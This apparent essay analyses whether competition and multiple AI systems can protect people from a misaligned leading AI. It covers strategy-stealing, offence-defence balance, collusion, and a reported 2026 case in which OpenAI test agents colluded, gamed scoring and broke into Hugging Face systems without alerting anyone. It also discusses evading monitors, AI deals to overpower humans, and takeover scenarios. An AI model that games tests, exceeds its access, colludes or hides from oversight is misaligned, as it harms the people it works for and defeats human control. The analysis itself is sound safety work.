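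Suppose each lawyer argues as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor says nothing useful, because a judge who knows only that most defendants are guilty will convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent client innocent, and half of the guilty ones too. When the judge hears "innocent", the client is equally likely to be innocent or guilty, and she acquits. She averages 5/3 points, which she could have got by convicting everyone, so the lawyers haven't helped her. Knowing the truth would give her 2 points. If the lawyers take each other into account, she gets 2 in every equilibrium.

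### What the experiments tested

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of imperfect models can come close to a user's values. They had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 ethical scenarios while playing an ordinary person, and treated these scores as the user's values. They had another model reword the instructions in 100 ways, and treated each version as a separate provider. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single version. For film ratings, with real people's average ratings as the target, the error was about 75 percent lower. A simple average of the versions did worse on films than the best single one, so the improvement there depended on the choice of weights.

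They also used an opinion survey, with nine language models as the providers and individual Americans as the users. The best combination of models again matched people's answers better than the best single model did.

This supports the idea that a mixture can be closer to a person than any of its parts. But the 100 providers in the ethics and film tests were one model given different instructions, most of which aimed at the same target. The theorem also depends on the largest error over all actions and states, while the experiments measured an average. A mixture that matches a user on 999 scenarios and is badly wrong on the last could have a low average error and still give her only a weak guarantee.

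In a separate simulation, up to six providers competed for one user in small artificial markets and one based on film ratings. For each market, Collina and colleagues calculated the user's outcome in the equilibrium that was worst for the user. It was never below the level the theorem guarantees, and sometimes equaled that level. In most cases, going from one provider to two significantly improved this outcome. This gives some reason to think that a market of three or four large AI companies could be competitive enough.

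### When competition fails the user

The baker did well because the two companies' biases were opposite. Suppose they also share a bias. Both earn money from a service contract that she doesn't need, worth 0.1 to either company and costing her 0.1. Both assistants now recommend the standard oven with the contract, leaving her with 0.66. Either company could win her over by dropping the contract, but it would lose 0.1 and gain nothing, since she would buy the same oven anyway. No weighted average of the companies' values can match hers, and ε rises to 0.1, so the theorem guarantees her only 0.56.

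More providers would help if their biases were unrelated. Collina and colleagues consider providers that all aim at the user's values and miss at random. A simple average is within ε of her values, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of providers is more than

ln(2 × actions × states / δ) / (2ε²)

With three ovens, six ways of matching them to the brochures, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5 percent, the formula gives about 330 independent providers. This is a conservative estimate, and far fewer could be enough if the weights are well chosen. But shared training makes real systems' errors correlated, so adding more systems soon stops helping.

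The companies could also collude. A Nash equilibrium rules out only gains that one company could make by acting alone. In the original example, without the contract, the standard oven maximises the weighted average of the two companies' utilities, so any other sale would leave at least one of them worse off. But a payment from the other company can make up for that loss. Suppose each 0.01 of utility is worth £40 to the budget company and £10 to the premium company. Selling the basic oven instead of the standard one gains the budget company £480 and costs the premium company £420. If the budget company pays the premium company £450 to recommend the basic oven too, each gains £30 overall and the baker gets a utility of 0.52.

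The baker also has to judge the assistants correctly. If she compares them only by the price of the ovens, she will always choose the budget assistant and get the basic oven. That is worse than the 0.64 she would have got from the premium company alone, so adding a competitor has hurt her. A user who prefers whichever assistant flatters her most causes the same problem, because the companies will compete to flatter her. Good advice also won't help her if she can't act on it, for instance because her bank will lend her only enough for the basic oven.

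The result also depends on whether providers can treat customers differently. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users with different values. If providers can tailor their models to each user, as chatbots with memory do, then under a similar condition every user does about as well as they would with an aligned model that had only the information all the providers share. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, as with an open-weight model, there can be an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything useful, because a provider may withhold information from everyone to stop some users acting on it in ways it dislikes. A stronger condition can restore the guarantee, but it fitted about 40 percent less well in a test on survey data.

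All these results assume that users draw the right conclusions from the models' output and that providers reach an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute. They also assume that each provider fixes its model's behaviour in advance. Collina and colleagues note that this last assumption fits today's models better than agents that remember and adapt.

When the leading system is misaligned, the assumption that matters most is that providers can influence the world only through the user's decisions. A company that wants to sell the baker an oven has to persuade her. The rogue trading agent can move money and rent computers without persuading anyone, so the bank can't protect itself by switching to another provider.

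## Whether aligned systems could hold off a misaligned leader

To stop the trading agent, the bank and its allies need aligned assistants and enough money, computing power and skill to counter whatever the agent does. People would probably start with far more of these resources than a rogue system has, and aligned AI might help them use their resources as well as the rogue system uses its own.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives an argument for this hope. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. People could form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group were as good as the AI at gaining influence, each of the 100 equal players could expect to end up with 1 percent of the influence over the future, so people together could expect to have 99 percent.

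The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which covers games where the players' shares always add up to one. If n players are interchangeable, each can expect a share of 1/n, so a coalition of k players can expect k/n. If the misaligned AI held 20 percent, people could form four groups that each held 20 percent and expect to keep 80 percent in total.

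All this depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that any plan a misaligned AI could use to gain influence has a counterpart that people with aligned AI could use equally well. The name comes from the theory of games like noughts and crosses, where an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. The second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. The first player doesn't need to copy the opponent's moves to do this, and Christiano's groups likewise don't need to wait and see what the AI does, as long as an equally good plan is open to them.

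They might not find that plan, though. Taylor's proofs cover much narrower cases than Christiano's argument, and one assumes that the coalition knows the other players' strategies. A bank facing a rogue agent doesn't know the agent's strategy, and might not even know it has an opponent.

A player's expected share also doesn't show whether the contest is winner-take-all. If one of 100 equal players eventually takes everything, each player's expected share is still 1 percent. But there is a 1 percent chance that the AI rules everyone and a 99 percent chance that one group of people rules all the others.

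### Where the symmetry could break

Christiano discussed eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that people may not know how to align AI, and so would have nothing to match the misaligned AI's planning. Even if they know how, aligned systems may be somewhat slower or more cautious. Suppose people start with 99 times the AI's resources, but theirs grow by 8 percent a year and the AI's by 10 percent. The AI would need about 250 years to catch up. If advanced AI sped up the whole economy, so that the rates were 50 percent and 100 percent, it would need only about 16 years.

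People are also easier to hurt than an AI, which can keep spare copies of itself and doesn't need food or air. A misaligned AI could threaten to kill them, and they might have no comparable threat to make in return. A war or a pandemic could devastate all 99 groups and leave the AI almost untouched.

The groups would also have to cooperate, while the AI might have only one plan to follow. For example, the bank would have to persuade its competitors to share information, and the police would have to persuade a judge to issue a warrant.

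People may also care less than the AI about the distant future. Christiano suggested counting only the resources that people devote to it. If they devote half, their 99 percent counts as 49.5, and the AI's share of long-run influence roughly doubles, from 1 percent to 2 percent. He thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the rest of the argument. Wei Dai replied in the comments that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's value if, on reflection, they would have wanted to save more.

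Dai also saw a conflict between deferring to a user and competing well. An assistant that respects its user's poor plans will lose to a system that simply pursues its own goal. Christiano answered that the user's instructions could be very broad. A user could tell an assistant to gain resources and keep them under the user's control, without telling it which companies to start. But he worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned system because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

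Dai suggested treating the assumption as a goal to work towards, and Christiano said he would welcome a separate name for that goal. The assumption is probably false, since several of these asymmetries are real. Treating it as a goal seems more useful because it gives people a list of things to fix, such as the cost of alignment and the difficulty of sharing warnings.

### When good values are a handicap

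The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, whether people might still lose after solving alignment completely. He distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard don't have to be strong themselves, because the guard's strength serves what they care about. In the same way, people could stay competitive by directing AI systems much more capable than they are.

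But the values themselves can be a disadvantage. The parents may forbid the guard to hurt bystanders, a rule the kidnapper doesn't have. People with good values may refuse to lie or steal, may have to protect frail human bodies, and may stop to ask whether a plan is right while a competitor goes ahead with it.

Carlsmith's hardest case is a "locust", a system whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If several parties were racing to settle the universe, each wasting fuel to get ahead, most of them would rather agree to slow down. Even an AI that valued only paperclips would have reason to agree, since the race would burn material it could make into paperclips. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner, and it would have no reason to accept a deal because burning resources is part of its goal.

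How much this matters depends on whether the owner of a galaxy could defend it. One commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80 percent chance that defenders would have the advantage, so ignoring locusts would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value. Carlsmith was less confident. He thought the best futures would probably require people to restrict competition from locusts, but he feared that whoever enforced the restrictions could become a tyrant.

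The everyday handicaps matter more in the case of the trading agent, because it can steal to pay for more computers and the bank can't. But obeying the law also helps the bank. People regard it as legitimate, so it can sue, borrow openly and call the police, while the agent would have to pay or deceive people to get their help.

### How much defence an attack requires

Having more resources than a misaligned AI protects people only if defence isn't too expensive. The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to stop an attack of a given cost. If people held 99 percent of the world's resources and the AI held 1 percent, they could spend up to £99 to stop each £1 of attack. But people also need resources for things like food and housing. If they spent a twentieth of their resources on defence while the AI spent everything on attack, they could afford only about £5 for each £1.

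The balance between attack and defence can change as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied simple mathematical models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software vulnerabilities. In both, extra investment by the two sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

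*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains this for software. An attacker can use any vulnerability the defender hasn't fixed, so the defender has to find and fix them all. But a program that doesn't change has only a finite number of vulnerabilities.

Suppose a bank's payment program has 20 vulnerabilities. The bank and an attacker search it separately, and each has the same probability p of finding any given one. The chance that the attacker finds it and the bank doesn't is p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable vulnerability is therefore

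1 − (1 − p(1 − p))²⁰

| Share of vulnerabilities each side finds | Chance that the attacker has one the bank missed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

When a bank and an attacker both search a little harder for vulnerabilities, the attacker gains at first, because they rarely find the same ones. Once the bank finds most of them, further searching mainly removes vulnerabilities the attacker could have used. A technology that makes everyone better at finding vulnerabilities could therefore make banks much less safe for a while and then much safer.

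In the same example, a weaker defender can hold off a stronger attacker if it finds nearly all the vulnerabilities. If the bank finds 99 percent of them, even an attacker that finds every one has only an 18 percent chance of getting in. The attacker's extra skill helps it very little because the bank has left so few vulnerabilities to find. If the bank finds only half, the same attacker is almost certain to succeed.

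This works only if the bank's systems can find every kind of vulnerability. If one of the 20 is too subtle for them but not for the leader, the leader will get in however long the bank searches. The bank also has to repair what it finds, and new vulnerabilities will appear whenever it changes the program.

### Barak's argument from relative power

Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that what an unaligned system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear weapons. With that arsenal two hundred years ago, it might have ruled the world. Today it is poor and isolated because other countries are far stronger. He thinks a single superintelligence with the goal of destroying humanity could succeed, but one of many might fail.

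Barak treats intelligence as something people can obtain with computing power. Some of it goes to attackers, some to defenders, and some to ordinary business. The world stays fairly orderly today because governments, police forces and companies devote more to safety than criminals and terrorists devote to harm. AI would make both sides more effective, so he expects this balance to survive as long as defenders keep enough of an advantage in intelligence, although the ratio they need might change. He also wants developers to keep devoting a fixed, large enough share of their computing power to safety.

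He also thinks very large attacks are disproportionately hard. Killing a thousand people in one attack is harder than killing the same number in many small ones, and killing the last survivors of a catastrophe would be harder still. He adds that governments could respond forcefully to a new danger, as they did with lockdowns during COVID-19.

Elsewhere in the essay, Barak argues that detection can give defenders the advantage. An attacker needs a chatbot to answer a dangerous question only once, but has to avoid suspicion on every attempt. Similarly, if a monitor has a 1 percent chance of detecting each suspicious action by the trading agent, it has about a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one in 300, assuming the chances are independent. An agent that knows about the monitor might choose actions that look ordinary, so the chances may be lower and may not be independent.

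Readers replied that defenders would have to succeed against every dangerous technology, including several that could arrive within a few years. If there were ten such technologies and defenders had a 95 percent chance of containing each, they would have only about a 60 percent chance of containing all ten. Raising that to 95 percent would require about a 99.5 percent chance for each. One of them also pointed out that people in 1825 could not have built a way to stop an asteroid within a few years, even though stopping one is possible.

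Barak answered that the advantage of attack over defence is not infinite. He thought 5,000 biologists preparing defences would have a good chance against 50 trying to do as much damage as possible. Another commenter thought that for at least one kind of biological attack, even more than 5,000 defenders might not be able to prevent a third of the population from dying. Neither had measured how many defenders are needed per attacker, and Barak said he was not a biology expert.

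The commenter also asked what counts as holding off an attack. An AI might kill 90 percent of people, fail to kill the rest, and still gain control because the survivors had lost most of their economic power. Barak's point about the last survivors is a reason to think extinction is less likely, but it does little to rule out this kind of takeover.

Barak and the commenter agreed on more than this exchange suggests. The commenter thought people might be able to win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans, and that the outcome would depend heavily on which AI systems they could use. Barak wanted defenders to dominate as the United States dominates North Korea, and did not think rough equality would be enough.

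Barak's argument applies best to a misaligned system that is one of many and has modest resources, and less well to a leader that already controls much of the world's computing power. Another reader expected the most capable systems to be misaligned at any given time, because developers who take more care will be slower. Barak expected customers to pay for alignment because it makes a system more useful. The reader answered that a deceptive system could seem useful until it was too late for the customer to switch.

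### Buterin and the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI. In one of its two endings, an American company called OpenBrain refuses to slow down in its race with China and deploys superintelligent systems that it wrongly believes are aligned. The American and Chinese AIs then strike a deal and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which replaces them and later kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

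Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI extraordinary new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He pointed out that the scenario has people curing cancer and ageing by 2029. He thought that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

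He gave rough estimates of this for airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate test results that let people know when to isolate by a factor of three, and better immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, they would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out.

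These factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well when the others are in place. A designed disease might also evade one of the measures. But Buterin argued only that a good chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had a lot to lose.

He thought defences like these could save most people only if three more things were true. Local authorities must control physical security, so that the leading AI can't switch it off. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

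Buterin is unusually optimistic about the second of these. He accepts that a superintelligent program for finding bugs would be dangerous if only attackers had it, but argues that if developers had it too, they could find the bugs before releasing their software, which would favour defence in the long run. His argument matches the lower half of the table above, where both sides search thoroughly. He also relied on a chart of falling bug rates that an AI research tool compiled for him, which is weaker evidence than his reasoning.

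To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have an AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. If they faced a superintelligent persuader, they would then have a slightly less intelligent analyst to help them. Not everyone would need one immediately, so he suggested starting with politicians, officials and engineers, who make many of the decisions that matter.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered the essay point by point. His main objection was that nobody in his scenario could build that analyst, because people never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone in the ending where they die. A small company might work out how in 2028, but by then OpenBrain's systems could be sabotaging its work or lobbying for rules against it.

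They could also sabotage OpenBrain's own defence projects. Tom Davidson, a researcher who replied to him, suggested a check. OpenBrain's employees could ask the AI for the 50 most promising ways to defend people, and have human experts write their own list separately. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts found, the employees would have some evidence of sabotage and could train against it.

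Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything. The AI could work visibly on many defences and neglect only those that would stop it, and the experts might not agree on which ones those were. He compared the employees to members of the public who want AI companies to accept limits on their power but can't agree on what to demand. Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, thought the employees would have much more influence over their own AI if all of them insisted on good defences. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different, but he had imagined that the company's leaders would trust the AI and only a few junior employees would suspect it.

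The two sides also disagreed about how close a follower must be. Kokotajlo thought an aligned system six months behind would probably lose. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected careful alignment work alone to delay a company by more than that. Davidson thought six months might not matter much, since factories, robots and other equipment could take years to spread. Both could be right about different attacks, since a six-month lead would help a misaligned system much more with hacking than with building enough robots to run the economy without people.

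Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, made the more general criticism that Buterin had shown particular weapons might fail, but a superintelligence would probably choose a better plan than any people could think of. This is a good reason not to trust a list of defences too much, but it doesn't show that a better plan exists for every situation. Cleaner air and secure software would also block many plans nobody has thought of.

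Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin's essay that defences would be more useful if AI progress took longer, that opposing all open-source AI could be risky, and that building one dominant system was not the only path forward. He disagreed with Buterin's preference for making people harder to hurt over hunting down those who would hurt them. He pointed out that people deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, because they can't wear body armour all day. He thought the most capable systems had to be aligned to avoid disaster, though perhaps less capable ones did not.

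So they mostly disagree about how many trustworthy builders of defences would be left when the leader turned against people. If one company had absorbed its competitors and its AI designed everyone's equipment, the attacker would be designing people's defences. If several companies were still independent and at least one had an aligned system, Buterin's defences would be much more realistic.

### Whether people would let their own AIs defend them

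Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even aligned systems might fail, because attacking may be easier than defending, defenders may not have enough resources, and people may not trust their own AIs enough to let them act.

The last of these is easy to imagine at the bank. Suppose its fraud assistant recommends freezing 40,000 accounts at once, based on a pattern that no employee can follow. If the assistant is right, a week of meetings could give the agent time to escape. But if it is wrong, or if someone has tampered with it, freezing the accounts would lock 40,000 innocent people out of their money. A cautious manager will refuse, which will usually be the right decision.

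People could avoid the delay by deciding in advance what the assistant may do. For example, it might hold any transfer for six hours without asking, but need a signature to hold it longer. This would handle attacks like those the bank had expected, but would do less against a leader that studied the rules and planned around them.

Byrnes doubts that better cyber security, global coordination and a more resilient society would be enough. He considers more extreme options, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or using friendly AGIs that people could no longer correct. He thinks these options are unlikely to be tried and could go disastrously wrong. An AGI that can act without permission can respond as quickly as the attacker, but if its makers have misjudged it, they have created a second uncontrollable system.

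Part of his case depends on how strong the first rogue systems are. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that some may be no stronger than humanity. A system that expects its developer to replace it within months might try to escape even with a poor chance of success, because it has less reason to wait than Hubinger's reader assumed in the mutiny example. A system might also overestimate itself, or want something much smaller than control of the world. If weak systems attacked early, people would get to practise defending against attacks they could survive, and would learn how far to trust their own assistants.

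Even after a warning, people may not prepare. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, asked people who expect defences to keep up why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage. He argued that if defensive AI naturally stayed ahead of harmful AI, this defence should have existed before the delusions appeared. His example shows that companies don't automatically build every defence they can. People might still prepare against losing their savings, because they would be more willing to pay for that protection.

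### Cyber security as a present test

Computer networks are the best place to look for evidence now, because attackers and defenders already use AI on them. In *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, Healey (2021) wrote that attackers had held the overall advantage for decades, and that reversing this would take innovations that work at scale across the internet. Today's AI systems, which came later, might be such an innovation or might help attackers more.

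*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several advantages for attackers and several for defenders. Attackers choose the target and the time, and they need to succeed only once. Defenders also have to keep their systems working reliably and get approval for changes. But there are more defenders than attackers, attacks take time, and an attacker may have to get through several layers of protection.

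Layers of defense can help a great deal against a leader that runs many copies of itself. Suppose a bank has three layers, each of which independently stops 90 percent of attempts, so that one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If the leader makes 1,000 independent attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If it makes 10,000, it is almost certain to succeed, but a fourth layer lowers that chance to 63 percent and a fifth lowers it to about 10 percent. The bank can offset each tenfold increase in attempts by adding one layer. Extra layers help much less if they all run on the same AI model and share a blind spot.

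*Tipping the Scales*, from the think tank CNAS (2025), argues that unreliable AI models favour attackers who accept more risk, including the risk of harming bystanders. A criminal whose tool fails nine times in ten may try again, but a hospital can't accept a security system that shuts down its intensive care unit once a month. *Tipping the Scales* nevertheless concludes that the technology doesn't predetermine which side will benefit, and that decisions about how to develop and deploy AI can change the outcome.

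Any overall verdict on whether cyberspace favours attackers may be too crude. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the balance between attack and defence is meaningful only for a specific operation between specific opponents. Stealing one company's files, for example, is a very different task from disabling a country's power supply. The fourth premise depends on whether defenders can protect what a leader would need to win, such as data centres, payment systems and military communications.

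Defenders had a head start in at least one important case in 2026. Anthropic's partners got Claude Mythos Preview before the public did, and major organisations then disclosed an unusually large number of vulnerabilities. If open-weight models lag as far behind in hacking as they do on Epoch's general index, weaker groups would catch up in about four months.

A four-month lead over attackers is enough for an organisation that fixes vulnerabilities quickly. If it fixes half of its remaining vulnerabilities every month, about 6 percent will be left when attackers catch up. An organisation that fixes a fifth every month will have 41 percent left. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* focuses on "trailing edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt new technology. They could be worse off than before, because they would face more capable attackers with the same defences.

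A count of disclosed vulnerabilities also doesn't show how many are left. If the bank in the payment program example had found ten, that could be half of them or nearly all. Two teams can estimate the total by searching the same program separately. Suppose one finds 40 vulnerabilities, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first did, so it probably found about half of all the vulnerabilities, which puts the total at around 100. But if both teams use AI models that miss the same kinds of vulnerabilities, their lists will overlap more than those of independent searches would. The estimate will then be too low, and the program will look safer than it is.

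The evidence from 2026 is encouraging mainly for defense against human attackers, because a company could decide to give its best model to defenders first. If that model were misaligned, defenders would be relying on the attacker to fix their systems. The model could report 99 vulnerabilities and withhold the hundredth to exploit later. Defenders would then need a second system, from a different developer, that was good enough to find the one it withheld.

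## Whether misaligned systems would join forces

Having many systems does little good if the misaligned ones collude. If the leading model withholds a vulnerability from the bank, a second system can protect the bank only if it reports what it finds. If the two systems have made a deal, the bank gets two clean reports and is still exposed. Buterin's defences have the same weakness, since they rely on builders who are independent of the leader.

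### What misaligned systems could offer each other

Misaligned systems with very different goals may still all want people not to interfere with them. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) draws on earlier proofs that, in a broad class of simple models, almost every goal gives an agent reason to avoid shutdown. The trading agent and a misaligned system that runs a power grid might both be better off without their owners, even if they shared no other interest.

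Suppose two misaligned systems each have a 10 percent chance of escaping human control alone and a 40 percent chance if they work together. If they agree to split whatever they gain equally, each can expect 20 percent of the total gains instead of 10 percent.

A deal between two misaligned systems to overpower people could fail because each could betray the other. Suppose that if both keep the deal until they have overpowered people, each has a 50 percent chance of ending up in control. If one attacks the other early, its chance rises to 51 percent and its partner's falls to 10 percent. If both attack early, each has a 20 percent chance, and people may survive. In this prisoner's dilemma, each system does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had kept the deal.

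Similar systems might still be able to keep a deal. Two exact copies in the same position will probably make the same choice, so each can ignore the cases where only one attacks. Keeping the deal then yields 50, compared with 20 for attacking. Systems that share a design but aren't exact copies may understand each other well enough to check whether a promise is sincere.

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that sufficiently advanced systems could join forces by reasoning about each other's code, even if their designs were different. People can't reliably reason about the code of a superintelligence, so they couldn't join such an agreement or check its terms.

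### What would set them against each other

Hubinger also expected near-copies to cooperate easily. The commenter who disagreed with him about fine-tuning objected that the same argument would apply to people, who are built very much alike but often fail to cooperate. Hubinger replied that AI systems would be much more alike than people are. But even identical systems can conflict if each pursues something for itself. For example, two copies of the trading agent at competing firms might each aim to grow its own firm's account, when one could gain only what the other lost.

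Another participant noticed that the ability to check promises also makes threats more believable. Two systems that can prove they will carry out a threat may be more likely to make one, and could end up in a ruinous fight. Developers may also tune near-copies of the same system to represent different clients, which could leave the copies with different ideas of a fair deal.

Systems from different developers face a more basic problem, which is that a system invited to join a conspiracy may report it. The trading agent takes this risk with every proposal until the systems can verify each other in the way Yudkowsky described. A system that reported the conspiracy would win people's trust and remove a competitor. In the example above, joining the trading agent is worth 20 percent of the prize to the power grid system, so the grid system would do better to inform if people offered informers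 something worth 25 percent.

Kokotajlo has considered a related offer, a reward for misaligned systems that turn themselves in. He worried more that people would break their word than that the systems would refuse. An AI system has no legal rights, so it couldn't enforce the contract, and a frightened public might demand that its owners shut it down anyway.

A large conspiracy is also hard to keep secret, provided its members decide independently. If each of 50 systems has a 2 percent chance of exposing the plan, the plan has about a 36 percent chance of staying secret (0.98^50). If all 50 are copies that decide alike, that chance is 98 percent. Kokotajlo thought systems would naturally divide by company, with every instance of one company's model on the same side. On that view, people should worry most about collusion within a single developer's products.

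### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents cooperated on something they knew people didn't want. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it had no plans to release. In each test, OpenAI gave an agent a program with a known weakness and told it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone.

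Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that other agents were fetching software from the same internal store and that it could leave messages for them there, so it asked them for ideas.

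For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They report that more than 50 agents had found the message board within a few hours, and that by 13 July about 1,200 had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files.

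Most of the agents were looking for a way to get a passing score on a task they couldn't do. They aimed to find clues about the scoring at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online, and it posted them on the board. The next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help.

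About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that were active on the board while it was growing. OpenAI says they downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the tests ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

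The agents shared tips and also assigned each other work. One agent with a large budget for its task became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the coordinator.

Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would teach the others something about the test. One hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then went ahead after others urged it to. It believed it had already disqualified itself and so was giving up very little ("own utility maybe already near zero"). Another agent proposed a similar experiment but called it off because it judged the risk to its task too great.

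Altruism wasn't the main motive for the attack either. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or expecting help in return. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

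Even near-copies had trouble trusting each other. Agents overwrote each other's work after others asked them to wait, and one announced a risky plan but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check who wrote a message, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

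A few agents showed some restraint. One refused to join because it recognised the attack as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that suggested the plan obeyed. But none alerted a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

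If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance that none did would be less than 1 in 100,000. So either each agent was extremely unlikely to report, or they tended to make the same decision. Both possibilities are a problem for plans to have copies of one model monitor each other.

Some details are uncertain. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of it. They caught it making several errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The account of the agents' motives depends on its judgement much more than the number of messages or the fact of the attack does.

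### Why one developer's agents are a limited test

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of Sol. The attack is therefore strong evidence that one developer's systems can collude, but weak evidence about whether systems from different developers can.

OpenAI's training may also have made its agents unusually cooperative. OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It provides a tool for this, but during training some agents found ways to communicate without it, and training then reinforced the habit. Serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. An agent trained to work alone might have treated the message board as a security problem. But another developer that rewards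 teamwork could produce agents just as willing to join in.

The agents also had very little to compete over, because one agent's passing score didn't lower another's. An agent could share a discovery and lose almost nothing. Misaligned systems competing for control of money or computers would have much more reason to betray each other. A better test would bring together agents from several developers, let one gain at another's expense, and give all of them an easy way to alert a person.

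Systems can help each other without making a deal. On 19 July, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. Both models came from OpenAI, but another developer's system could have used the keys just as easily. If the trading agent leaves a stolen password where other systems can find it, the power grid system can use it without trusting the trading agent.

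The fifth premise is therefore doubtful for copies of one model and still open for systems from different developers. The bank would be wise to give its second system a direct way to contact a person and a clear instruction to report other systems. OpenAI's agents saw no way to report and had no sense that reporting was part of their task.

### Whether variety brings an earlier warning

OpenAI's agents caused trouble while people could still stop them. Alignment researchers call this a warning shot, meaning visible harm from a misaligned system early enough to prompt correction. In 2020, Hubinger and several others debated whether a warning shot would happen, and whether it would be more likely if systems differed from one another.

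The commenter listed five ways it could happen:

- A system is too incompetent to have clear goals, but does something bad enough to show that more capable systems built the same way would be dangerous.
- A misaligned system tries to deceive people and they catch it.
- A misaligned system knows that its developer will soon replace it, so it tries a plan that will probably fail.
- A person demonstrates convincingly that a system is misaligned.
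- Another AI system demonstrates it.

The commenter thought similarity among systems would make only the last of these less likely. Hubinger thought similarity would also make people less likely to catch a failed deception, because copies could all act at once and a joint revolt is less likely to fail. And he thought a system would have less reason to act early if its replacement was likely to share its goal.

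The participant who compared the problem to a mutiny explained the analogy using three skills: taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would work. If systems get good at deception and judgement before they can take over, they will wait, and their first attempt will succeed. This could happen even if all three skills improve gradually.

The commenter accepted that people might never see a failed takeover, but expected plenty of smaller deceptions by AIs, such as tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money, because people constantly deceive each other without trying to conquer the world. The other participant replied that the executive would try to recover the money and shut the system down, so a system with long-term plans would hold back. An exception would be a system with a short-term goal that it could achieve before anyone noticed.

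The commenter later put numbers on these expectations, assuming that AI improves without sudden jumps and that people haven't solved the problem by the time systems capable of each kind of harm are doing a lot of work.

| Kind of warning | Example | Chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage or loss of trust | A cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under the rug | 95% |
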